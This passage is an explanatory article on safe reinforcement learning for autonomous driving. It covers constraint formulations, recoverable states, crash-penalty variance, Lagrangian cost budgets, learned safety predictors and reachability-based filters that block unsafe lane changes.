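# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: limited exploration and the extraction of safe policies from simulators

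## Why constraints that must always hold limit exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent or the learner, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for playing Go and chess, learned its games this way with no human examples. Researchers also use the method to teach simulated cars when to brake, change lanes or overtake. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this within limits that reward alone does not enforce, such as a ban on collisions.

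In *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning methods for traffic with many vehicles, Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues (2022) observed that an autonomous vehicle must satisfy its safety constraints at all times, which limits the exploration that reinforcement learning depends on. Exploration means trying actions whose consequences the learner does not yet know. They added that one can train a policy in a simulator and then extract a safe policy from it, but that nobody had yet applied such methods successfully to complex control problems with several agents. The survey spends only a few lines on this and gives no argument for the claim that safety constraints limit exploration. For the simulator approach, it cites a 2021 paper co-written by three of the survey's five authors, so they were assessing their own line of work.

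### What exploration is for

The standard model of the learner's problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a state $s$: for a car, its own speed and lane and the positions and speeds of the cars around it. The learner picks an action $a$, such as braking or changing lanes. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the learner receives a reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Two quantities measure how good a policy is:

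$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The value $V$ of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. The value $Q$ of an action is the total it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

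Given $Q$ for the best policy, a learner would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state. But $P$ is unknown, so the learner has to estimate $Q$ from samples, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. An action the learner has never taken in a similar state has no samples, so its estimated value is a guess. Learning algorithms therefore mix exploitation, which means taking the action with the highest estimated value so far, with exploration. Some encourage exploration with a bonus. R-MAX, for example, adds the largest possible reward to every transition it has sampled too few times, so that unfamiliar actions have high estimated values until the learner has tried them often enough.

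Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that the guarantees of almost all such methods depend on ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other by some policy. Under this assumption, the learner can recover from any mistake. That is true of a program that plays a video game, which can restart after losing, but not of a helicopter, which cannot fly back to where it started after a crash. Most physical systems, they wrote, would break before they had explored much.

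### Three kinds of constraint

Papers in this field use "constraint" for conditions that are much stricter in some cases than in others. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collected seven formulations and worked out how they relate. Three matter most for driving. Let $c(s,a)$ be a cost between 0 and 1 that measures how unsafe a step is, let a trip last from step 0 to step $H$, and let $\xi$ be the limit.

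A cost budget bounds the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{h}\,c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi .$$

Single trips may exceed the budget as long as the average does not. A chance constraint bounds the probability that a trip contains any unsafe state at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,s_h\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } h\le H\,\big]\le \xi .$$

A hard constraint applies to every step separately and allows no exceptions:

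$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,c(s_h,a_h)\le \xi\,\big]=1\quad\text{for every } h .$$

A budget can stand in for a chance constraint. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per trip therefore guarantees that at most one trip in a hundred contains a violation. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the budget. If one trip in a thousand contains a violation and that violation lasts a hundred steps, the average is 0.1 unsafe steps per trip, ten times the budget.

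Discounting weakens the link between a limit on an expected total and the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires that the expected discounted total not exceed zero. With a discount factor of $\gamma=1$, this caps the probability of a violation over a run of length $T$ at $\delta$. With a smaller $\gamma$, the probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, with $\gamma=0.99$, a collision 50 seconds into the trip has $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent, of the weight of a collision at the start.

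Some budgets also let steps with costs below a threshold offset steps with costs above it over a trip. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) criticised such formulations in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. Under such a rule, a car could offset a second of tailgating by keeping a generous gap for a minute. Their measure adds up only the excess over the threshold, so safe steps cannot offset violations.

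Under a chance constraint, whether an action is allowed can depend on how much risk the agent has already taken, so the agent has to keep track of that risk. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an action that fails one time in ten, under a rule that the probability of failure within four steps may be at most 0.1. The agent may take the action once but not again. Moldovan and Abbeel had made the same point with a small example and concluded that under a probabilistic rule, only whole policies can be called safe, not single states or actions. A hard constraint is simpler because it rules out the risky action from the start, and a fixed list of permitted actions for each state is enough to enforce it.

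It also matters when the constraint begins to apply. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that reach the required safety only once training has converged from those that also guarantee it during training. The first kind mostly uses budgets. The second kind, which a car needs if it learns on a public road, mostly uses constraints that apply at every step.

### Recoverable states

A hard constraint against collisions forbids much more than collisions. Some states involve no contact between cars and yet leave no way to rule it out. Xiong and colleagues define these states by working backwards from the end of the trip. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of unsafe states, and set $\mathcal{U}_H=\mathcal{U}$. Then for each earlier step

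$$\mathcal{U}_h=\mathcal{U}_{h+1}\cup\{\,s:\ \text{every action } a \text{ has some possible next state in } \mathcal{U}_{h+1}\,\}.$$

A state is added to the set if no action can guarantee that the car stays out of the set at the next step. Könighofer and colleagues run the same backward calculation until the set stops growing, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. The states left outside the set are recoverable, meaning that the car can still avoid a violation permanently. These states form an invariant: each has at least one action that leads only to recoverable states, so a car that starts in a recoverable state and takes only such actions will always remain in one.

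The calculation accounts for which next states are possible but not how likely they are, so a manoeuvre that another driver makes once in a million trips counts as much as one that drivers make every day. Ignoring likelihood makes the guarantee absolute, but Könighofer and colleagues concede that it can also be overly conservative.

An example with two cars shows the size of the forbidden region. A car at 30 m/s follows another at 20 m/s in the same lane, and both can brake at 5 m/s². A car at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so the follower needs 90 m and the leader 40 m. If the leader brakes as hard as it can and the follower responds at once, the gap when the leader starts braking must exceed 50 m to avoid a collision. If the follower takes one second to react, it covers another 30 m before braking, and the gap must exceed 80 m.

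Suppose the follower reacts instantly and the gap is 45 m. No collision has occurred, and none will if the leader keeps driving. But if the leader brakes fully, it stops after 40 m, which leaves the follower 85 m to stop in. The follower needs 90 m, so it hits the leader at about 7 m/s. Without a free lane to swerve into, no action the follower takes at 45 m can rule out this collision. The state is therefore not recoverable, and a hard constraint forbids entering it.

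A learner held to the 80 m rule never collects a sample at these speeds with a shorter gap. The missing samples matter if the rule is inexact. If the follower can really brake at 8 m/s², its braking distance drops from 90 m to about 56 m, and the gap it needs, including reaction time, falls from 80 m to about 46 m. The model then forbids gaps between 46 and 80 m that are in fact safe. The car can easily find part of this error while obeying the rule, by braking hard on an empty road and measuring the result. But it cannot learn how other drivers behave when a faster car comes up to 60 m behind them, because that data can only be collected at 60 m.

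The model can also be wrong in the other direction. If it is the leader that can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, and the follower needs a gap of 95 m. A learner that keeps to 80 m is then unsafe, even though its model counts that gap as safe. Könighofer and colleagues stress that such a guarantee holds only relative to the model behind it.

### What a learner must know before it starts

The braking rule relied on speeds, braking rates and a formula that somebody supplied. Without such help, a learner cannot discover the safe region for itself if it has to be safe from the first step. Two worlds might look identical at the start, with action A leading to a crash only in the first and action B only in the second. A learner with no prior knowledge picks A with the same probability $p$ in both worlds, because it cannot tell them apart. It crashes with probability $p$ in the first and $1-p$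 in the second, and one of these is at least a half. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls this the fundamental obstacle of the field: the learner has to find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, and with no further assumption it can only guess.

Formal results on hard constraints assume that the learner already knows some safe behavior. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) assumes an initial set of actions that are certain to be safe, because learning with no violations is impossible otherwise. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assumes a known safe course through a whole episode, since without one the learner could not avoid unsafe states even in its first episode.

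Xiong and colleagues dropped the assumption and worked out how much violation results. Their learner treats every state as safe until its data show otherwise. With $S$ states and $T$ steps of experience, its total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{ST}$, so four times as much driving leads to about twice as much violation. The average per step shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps rising. They also proved that this growth rate is close to the best possible. Any algorithm that keeps its loss of reward below a fixed fraction of the maximum in every environment will, in some environment, incur a violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the learner's total violation stops growing with $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

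*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives a related result for a simpler problem, in which the learner chooses repeatedly among slot machines, some of them unsafe. The learner can discard all the unsafe machines after a finite expected number of rounds, but the faster it does so, the more likely it is to discard safe ones as well. Neither result brings the number of violations to zero. That may be acceptable for slot machines or software, but each violation by a car may be a collision.

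A learner that starts from known safe states can gradually extend its exploration to others. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested this on a simulated rover with an unknown map. The rover starts from points known to be safe and tries only moves that its data already show to be safe. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm keeps a list of all constraint functions that still fit the observations. Actions that every function on the list permits form a pessimistic set, and actions that at least one permits form an optimistic set. The learner looks for good actions in the optimistic set but acts only from the pessimistic one, and the two sets approach each other as observations rule out functions. The method depends on graded feedback, because a measurement of how close the car came to the limit gives information about neighbouring actions, while a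 bare "no crash" gives hardly any.

Sometimes the pessimistic set does not grow enough. Sridharan and Yoo define a quantity that measures, at each step, the tension between earning reward and learning about the constraint. They prove that if this quantity stays large, no safe algorithm ever closes the gap to the best safe action. A learner also has little room to experiment when its only known safe behaviour is already close to the limit. Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound on lost reward that contains the term $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is essentially the margin by which the known safe behaviour stays under the limit, so halving the margin quadruples this term.

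Besides a safe start, the learner needs a way to judge where an untried action could lead. Shi and colleagues assume that it knows which next states are possible for every state and action, but not how probable they are. The learner will eventually reach any unsafe state missing from this list of possible next states, and it may never take the best action if the list wrongly includes an unsafe state that cannot follow from it.

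Moldovan and Abbeel instead represent prior knowledge as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways the world might work. They call a policy $\delta$-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over that belief. The agent doesn't know which world is the true one, so it must rely on a single return route to meet this threshold. Being sure that some way back exists doesn't help if the agent doesn't know whether it goes left or right. Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can compute quickly, but it may explore less than it safely could. They wanted the agent to act like a driver who, to learn to handle snow, first goes slowly to a wide open space.

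The importance of good prior knowledge can be quantified. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, start from a model that gives, for each state and action, a set of next states guaranteed to include the true one. They compute the largest region in which the learner can stay safe under any dynamics the model allows, collect data throughout it, use the data to shrink the sets, and compute the region again. To expand the region, they must shrink sets outside it using only data from inside. They prove that this is possible only if observations inside the region provide information about the dynamics outside, and they rely on a bound $L$ on how fast the dynamics can change between neighbouring state-action pairs.

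One of their tests resembles driving a car on a short track. A point moves along a line with positions from −20 to 20, speeds from −15 to 15 and five possible accelerations, and leaving these ranges is a violation. The true value of $L$ is 1.73. With that value, the region grew to 100 per cent of what is really safe in eight rounds, and with 1.90 it did so in ten. With 2.00, an overestimate of 16 per cent, it stopped at about 1 per cent. The learner also began with exact knowledge of the dynamics close to standstill in the middle of the track. When Yang and colleagues reduced the area this knowledge covered, the region stopped at 0.44 per cent. Exploration caused no violations. On a pendulum, which has more complicated dynamics, the region reached only 52 per cent with the standard settings.

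These are toy problems with a few thousand state-action pairs, and the coarse grid may partly explain the sudden collapse. They still make the first half of the 2022 observation more precise. How much a hard constraint limits exploration depends on how good the prior model is, and a modest excess of caution can prevent nearly all exploration. More recent methods still need a starting point. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its learner always has some safe policy to choose from, but the proof assumes a set of policies known in advance to be safe with a margin to spare.

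### What a simulator changes

A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so the learner can try gaps of 60, 30 and 5 m, collide, restart and keep the data. It no longer needs a known safe action or a cautious model to begin with, and a reset undoes the mistakes that Moldovan and Abbeel called unforgivable. Yang and colleagues say that this kind of training removes the need for safe exploration, but add that perfect simulators are rarely available for driving.

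Penalizing collisions during training doesn't guarantee a safe policy, because training raises the expected reward and the penalty is only one term in it. Könighofer and colleagues note that even after the agent stops exploring and takes only the actions it rates best, it may choose an unsafe one.

Testing a policy in simulation cannot guarantee that it will always satisfy a constraint. If a policy completes $N$ independent simulated trips without a crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its crash rate is below roughly $3/N$. After 10,000 such trips, the rate could still be about 0.03 per cent, or 300 crashes per million trips. This bound applies only to traffic like the simulator's. A hard constraint must hold in every state, so guaranteeing it requires a proof about a stated model, or a safety filter that blocks unsafe actions while the car drives. It is hard to prove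 properties of a large neural network, which is the reason to extract a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, after training.

Both routes get harder with every vehicle added. The backward calculation of recoverable states runs over the combined states of all vehicles, and Könighofer and colleagues say the best current methods can handle models with billions of states. If one vehicle has a thousand possible states, three vehicles have a billion and five have $10^{15}$, unless the model can be simplified. If each of the five has five actions, the calculation must consider 3,125 joint actions at every step. The vehicles may also be learning at the same time. As Schmidt and colleagues explain, the other vehicles are part of each vehicle's environment, so the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ shift as the others change their policies. A proof that assumed fixed policies for the other vehicles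 may no longer hold after the next round of training.

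## Teaching safety through penalties and cost budgets

Keeping a learner inside the recoverable states requires a model of traffic before the first trip. The softer alternative lets the car leave those states, but each collision either reduces its reward or adds to a cost that training must keep within a budget. Nobody needs to calculate a safe region beforehand, but the learner can now trade crashes for reward, so somebody has to decide how heavily crashes count.

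### How large the penalty must be

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) calculates how large the crash penalty would have to be for a car that learns to overtake. The return $R$ is the total reward of one attempt. Without a crash, it lies between −1 and 1, and is high for smooth, completed manoeuvres and low for staying stuck in lane. A crash has probability $p$ and gives a return of $-r$.

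Crashes therefore lower the expected return by $pr$. Suppose $p=10^{-6}$ and the designer sets $r=1{,}000$. Crashes then lower the expected return by 0.001 per attempt, while completing one more overtaking in a thousand can raise it by up to 0.002. A learner that maximizes expected return will accept the crash risk to complete more overtakings. For the penalty to matter, $pr$ has to be about as large as the ordinary rewards, so $r$ has to be about $1/p$, which here is a million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for $r$ to be much larger than $1/p$.

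Such a penalty makes the return extremely noisy. The variance is $\mathbb{E}[R^2]-\mathbb{E}[R]^2$. Crashes alone contribute $pr^2$ to the first term, and the size of the mean is at most $pr+(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\;\ge\; pr^2-\big(pr+(1-p)\big)^2\;\approx\; pr^2 .$$

With $p=10^{-6}$ and $r=10^6$, the first term is $10^{-6}\times10^{12}$, or a million, and the second is about 4, so the standard deviation is about 1,000 for a quantity that stays between −1 and 1 in all but one attempt in a million. Averaging over $n$ attempts divides the variance by $n$. Reducing the standard error to 0.1, the most a policy can gain by completing 5 per cent more overtakings, therefore takes $10^6/0.1^2$, or 100 million, attempts. With the paper's own example of $p=10^{-9}$, it takes a thousand times as many.

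The noise passes straight into learning. The method in the paper, policy gradient, runs a batch of attempts and shifts the network's parameters $\theta$ along the average of

$$\hat\nabla = R\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

which makes the actions in high-return attempts more likely and those in low-return attempts less likely. In batches of 10,000 attempts, about 99 batches in 100 contain no crash, and those updates take no account of crashes at all. The remaining batch usually contains one. That crash pulls the batch average down by 100 and swamps everything else the batch had to teach, and the update discourages every action in the fatal attempt, including the harmless ones.

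Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the return made before the action, is a standard remedy for noisy gradients, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. Even a perfect estimate of the average helps little, since subtracting an average of about −1 from a return of −1,000,000 leaves −999,999. They add that any learning algorithm needs $1/p$ attempts on average before it sees a crash.

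The difficulty comes late in training. Early in training, the policy crashes often, so $p$ is large and a modest penalty is enough. As the policy improves, crashes become rarer, so the penalty must be larger and there is less data about them.

### Taking safety out of the learned part

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no numerical trick would solve this and that the hard constraints belong outside the learning. They split the policy into a learned part and a planner that involves no learning. The learned part maps the traffic situation to what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label marking every other vehicle as one to give way to, go ahead of or keep a distance from. The planner then turns the Desires into a path.

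The planner considers paths of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, and gives each a cost for departing from the Desires. If another car is labeled "give way", for instance, a path gets a higher cost unless it reaches the crossing point at least half a second after that car. The planner picks the lowest-cost path that satisfies the hard constraints. Two examples in the paper are that no point may lie off the road and that none may lie close to the predicted position of another vehicle at nearly the same time. The learner no longer needs a million-point penalty to discourage crashes, because the planner is supposed to reject any path that leads to one.

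A second change reduces the variance of the gradient, which grows with the number of decisions in an attempt (about 250). The learned part chooses in a hierarchy, first whether to change lanes, then whether to go or wait, then how to treat each car. The lower levels can learn from stretches of 20 to 30 decisions.

The safety of the split depends on the planner's constraints and predictions. The two example constraints do not ensure that a car can still avoid a crash. In the earlier case of a car at 30 m/s, 45 m behind another at 20 m/s, the gap is still above 30 m after one second even if the leader brakes fully, so a one-second plan passes both checks although a crash may already be unavoidable. The planner would also need a braking-distance rule and correct predictions of the other cars' motion. The paper's test does not settle how well the design works. The paper shows simulated cars merging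 from two sides into each other's lanes, but gives no crash rates or comparison with other methods. Because the software was proprietary, it calls the test a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

### Making rare crashes less rare

Simulators offer a way round the rarity that the 2016 argument takes for granted, since whoever runs one can make dangerous situations common. If crashes occur at a raised rate $q$ in training, and the learner multiplies each crash by $p/q$ to correct for this, the expected return stays the same. The method is called importance sampling. The crash term in the variance becomes

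$$q\Big(\frac{p}{q}\,r\Big)^2=\frac{p^2r^2}{q},$$

which equals $1/q$ when $r=1/p$. If one simulated attempt in ten ends in a crash, the term is 10 instead of a million. The bound of $1/p$ attempts disappears too.

The correction needs the true probability $p$. *FIRE* (2022), which applies importance sampling to learning how to manage computer servers, uses the actual probability of a server failure in the correction weight. A server operator may know this probability. For a car, the corresponding number is how often a real driver cuts in at 5 m, and if the simulator's figure is ten times too low, the learner gives crashes from such cut-ins a tenth of their proper weight. A large number of variables is also a problem. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), the variance of importance sampling can become so large in complex traffic that many existing methods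 handle only short scenes with few moving vehicles.

Liu and Feng propose to learn from safety-critical data only. They assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and prove that discarding it then leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If squared gradients are also as large on average in ordinary data as in critical data, and critical events make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the variance falls by at least a factor of $1/\rho$, which is a million for $\rho=10^{-6}$. They expect this second assumption to be roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. It is false with a crash penalty of a million, because nearly all the variance then comes from the crashes, and discarding uneventful trips removes hardly any of it. In the 2022 version of the paper, they add that crashes alone are not enough as critical data, because the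 learner also needs near-misses to see what successful avoidance looks like.

The best-known result in this line of work, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), trains simulated background vehicles rather than the car being tested. These vehicles learn to create dangerous encounters, so that a finished car can be tested in far fewer miles. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes how the training works. It starts in critical states, removes uncritical states from the record, connects those that remain, and passes the crash signal back along the shortened chain. Estimating the crash rate of a fixed policy is easier than improving a policy whose weaknesses change with every update.

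Generated dangerous traffic also helps train cars. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a policy trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65 per cent of tests. Training against generated dangerous traffic reduced this to 15.95 per cent, and choosing the scenarios by how much the policy could still learn from them reduced it to 11.80 per cent. Choosing scenarios this way also took 40.6 per cent fewer steps to get the crash rate below 16 per cent than training on unselected dangerous scenarios. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains a network to predict risk and adds a distance-based training signal, so that the network can learn from close encounters as well as from the few collisions.

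These results leave the 2016 argument mostly untested. At a crash rate of 11.8 per cent, $1/p$ is about 8, and a penalty of 8 causes no serious noise. The argument is about reducing the crash rate from one in ten to one in a million, and none of these training experiments comes near that. The rare-event methods do refute the claim that every learner needs $1/p$ attempts, at least in a simulator with the right frequencies. But they do not change the objective, so a learner with perfect estimates would still accept the risk of a crash whenever the expected gain exceeded $pr$.

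### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

A cost budget spares the designer from choosing $r$. The designer sets a limit $b$ on the expected cost $C(\theta)$ of a trip, and the algorithm finds a penalty that enforces it. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which acts as a price per unit of cost. With $J(\theta)$ for the expected return, the combined objective is

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(C(\theta)-b\big),$$

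and training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha_\theta\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha_\lambda\,(C(\theta)-b)\big).$$

The first update improves the policy using the current penalty weight $\lambda$. The second raises $\lambda$ when the policy's cost is above the budget $b$ and lowers it when the cost is below. With $b=1$, a measured cost of 3 and a step size $\alpha_\lambda$ of 0.05, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 per update.

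The penalty weight can rise only after the policy has exceeded its cost budget, so the method needs violations to work. The weight also tends to overshoot, because it keeps rising until the cost falls below the budget, and by then it may be high enough to make the car too cautious. The weight then falls, and the cost rises again. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes such oscillations when the step sizes are badly set. One variant, TRPO-PID, damps them with a rule from control engineering that also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing.

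Adjusting the multiplier automatically does not solve the problem of rare events either. Suppose the budget is one crash in a million trips, the policy meets it exactly, and each update uses 10,000 trips. In about 99 updates out of 100, the measured crash rate is zero and the multiplier falls slightly. In the other, the measured rate is a hundred times the budget and the multiplier jumps. These changes cancel on average, but a single update gives almost no information about whether the policy is within the budget. The multiplier would also have to grow as large as the hand-set penalty it replaces to outweigh the same gains from reckless driving.

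*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second multiplier to make training itself safer. This multiplier rises when a separate trained network rates the next few states of the trip as unsafe. The signal arrives sooner than a trip's total cost, but the network can be wrong, and the multiplier still discourages unsafe actions without blocking them.

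### Predicting violations

Early penalties can also make a learner too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a small grid island, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. After some early failures, the agent rated nearly every square as dangerous and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers gave it the distance to the nearest water, it explored the island and learned to reach the goal.

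A car is not given such a distance, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to estimate it. After every trip, the algorithm labels each state with the number of steps until the next violation, up to a fixed horizon. The network learns to predict a probability distribution over this number, which the policy receives as an extra input. The policy can then distinguish risky states from harmless ones without relying on reward alone.

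The labels record only what happened on past trips. If a car follows at 45 m and the leader never brakes, the state is labelled safe, although the backward calculation of recoverable states would exclude it. Mani and colleagues also concede that the method misses distant dangers. A state that leads inevitably to an unsafe one looks safe if the violation is many steps ahead.

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested the idea on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of NuPlan. They drew 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from each dataset and replayed them in the MetaDrive simulator, with surrounding vehicles that react to the learner. The scenes are short, averaging about 130 m of road for Waymo and 90 m for NuPlan. The policy receives simulated distance readings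 out to 50 m and controls steering and acceleration. Colliding or leaving the road costs 2 points. The predictor looks 60 steps ahead.

They added the predictor to five existing algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian uses the multiplier update above, and TRPO-PID uses the damped version. CPO limits each update to policies it estimates are within the budget. OnCRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost, and P3O adds a penalty to the objective when the policy goes over budget. Each agent trained for 3.84 million steps, with four random seeds. The table gives each result first without the predictor, then with it. Success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, and cost is the average per scene.

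| Algorithm | Waymo success | Waymo cost | NuPlan success | NuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |
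| Recorded driver | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The predictor mostly helped on the Waymo scenes, but on NuPlan it more than doubled the cost for two of the five algorithms. One of these, OnCRPO, also reached its destination less often. Only P3O improved on both cost and trip completion in both datasets. CPO became more cautious, with lower costs but fewer completed trips. In Mani and colleagues' artificial driving scenes, it had been one of the algorithms that benefited most clearly, with its success rate rising from 0.09 to 0.47.

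Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each agent on the dataset it had not trained on. When agents trained on Waymo were tested on NuPlan, the predictor lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms. CPO with the predictor reached a cost of 0.86 and a success rate of 0.83, both better than when it had trained on NuPlan. They attribute this to the greater variety of the Waymo scenes. When agents trained on NuPlan were tested on Waymo, the predictor lowered the cost for only two algorithms, and TRPO-PID's cost rose from 2.95 to 5.43. Across all 20 comparisons, on familiar and unfamiliar data, the predictor lowered the cost in 13, but the success rate also rose in only six of those.

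The predictor helped most clearly when sensors were noisy. Even slight Gaussian noise in the distance readings raised CPO's cost from about 2 to more than 10, but adding the predictor kept it below 3 at every noise level tested. Real disturbances such as rain or glare are less regular than this noise.

Many of the differences are statistically significant, but the test compares the same 1,000 scenes with and without the predictor. It measures how consistent the difference is across scenes, and provides little evidence about whether a newly trained agent would show it again.

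### What a budget permits

A cost budget limits very little during training. Mani and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning usually cannot guarantee that a learner never tries a policy that exceeds the budget. In their driving task, where the budget was 1 and every collision added to the cost, the eight methods in their main comparison accumulated total costs of about 2,000 to 10,000 during training. A higher starting multiplier reduces violations but also reduces exploration. In their tests with a simulated robot hand and a walking robot, stricter safety settings led to fewer failures but worse final performance. On a public road, a designer would have to choose between more real crashes and a car that learns less.

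Once an agent is deployed, the budget limits only its average cost, and only in traffic like that in training. If each collision counts as 1, a budget of 1 allows one collision per trip on average. Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not state the budget they used, so we cannot tell from their costs whether the agents stayed within it. The costs are also very uneven. For PPO-Lagrangian with the predictor on the Waymo scenes, the mean is 1.54 and the standard deviation 7.13, so a minority of scenes must account for most of the total. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that limits on expected cost can still permit violations when conditions differ from those in training.

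P3O with the predictor had the highest success rate on the Waymo scenes, and its safety cost was about a third lower than that of P3O alone. It still left the road in 9 per cent of the scenes, or roughly once every 1.4 km. Training of this kind makes violations rarer but cannot rule one out on any particular trip. Ruling them out requires something outside the learned policy to reject unsafe actions. The planner in the 2016 design does this, provided its constraints are sufficient and its predictions are correct.

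## Blocking unsafe lane changes during training

A filter that rejects unsafe actions can run from the first training step, so that the car stays in recoverable states while it explores. In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built such a filter for highway driving in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. They also trained agents without it, so their results show both what the filter prevents and what drawbacks it has.

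The agent drives on a highway with two or three lanes and has to reach a goal area ahead. It can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. It observes 16 numbers, mostly the distances and relative speeds of up to six surrounding vehicles within 150 m. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision. It also receives smaller rewards for progress and smaller penalties for tailgating.

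### Checking each manoeuvre

Before each decision, the filter calculates where the other vehicles could be over the next few seconds. It uses reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state a system can reach, not just the most likely one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, a follow-up study by Wang and Althoff, describes how to build these sets from three simplified models. The first limits only how hard a vehicle can accelerate, brake or swerve. The second keeps it to permitted lanes and speeds and rules out reversing. The third excludes positions a driver could reach only by breaking the required safe distance from the learning car. A position counts as possibly occupied if all three models allow it. When a driver breaks a rule, the program relaxes or drops the corresponding assumption.

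The filter then checks each of the agent's possible actions. A planner generates many paths of up to 2.7 seconds for the action, discards those the car could not physically drive, and picks the best of the rest. The action is safe if, on this path, the car stays clear of the predicted areas in every time interval and ends in a recoverable state, which Krasowski and colleagues call invariably safe. To test whether the final state is recoverable, the planner adds full braking to the end of the path. The car never has to brake this way, but the test confirms that it could. The 2016 planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not require a recoverable final state.

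Finally, the filter masks the unsafe actions, so the agent can choose only among the safe ones. If no safe action remains, an adaptive cruise control takes over. It keeps the car in its lane, and a separate proof shows that it stays safe indefinitely.

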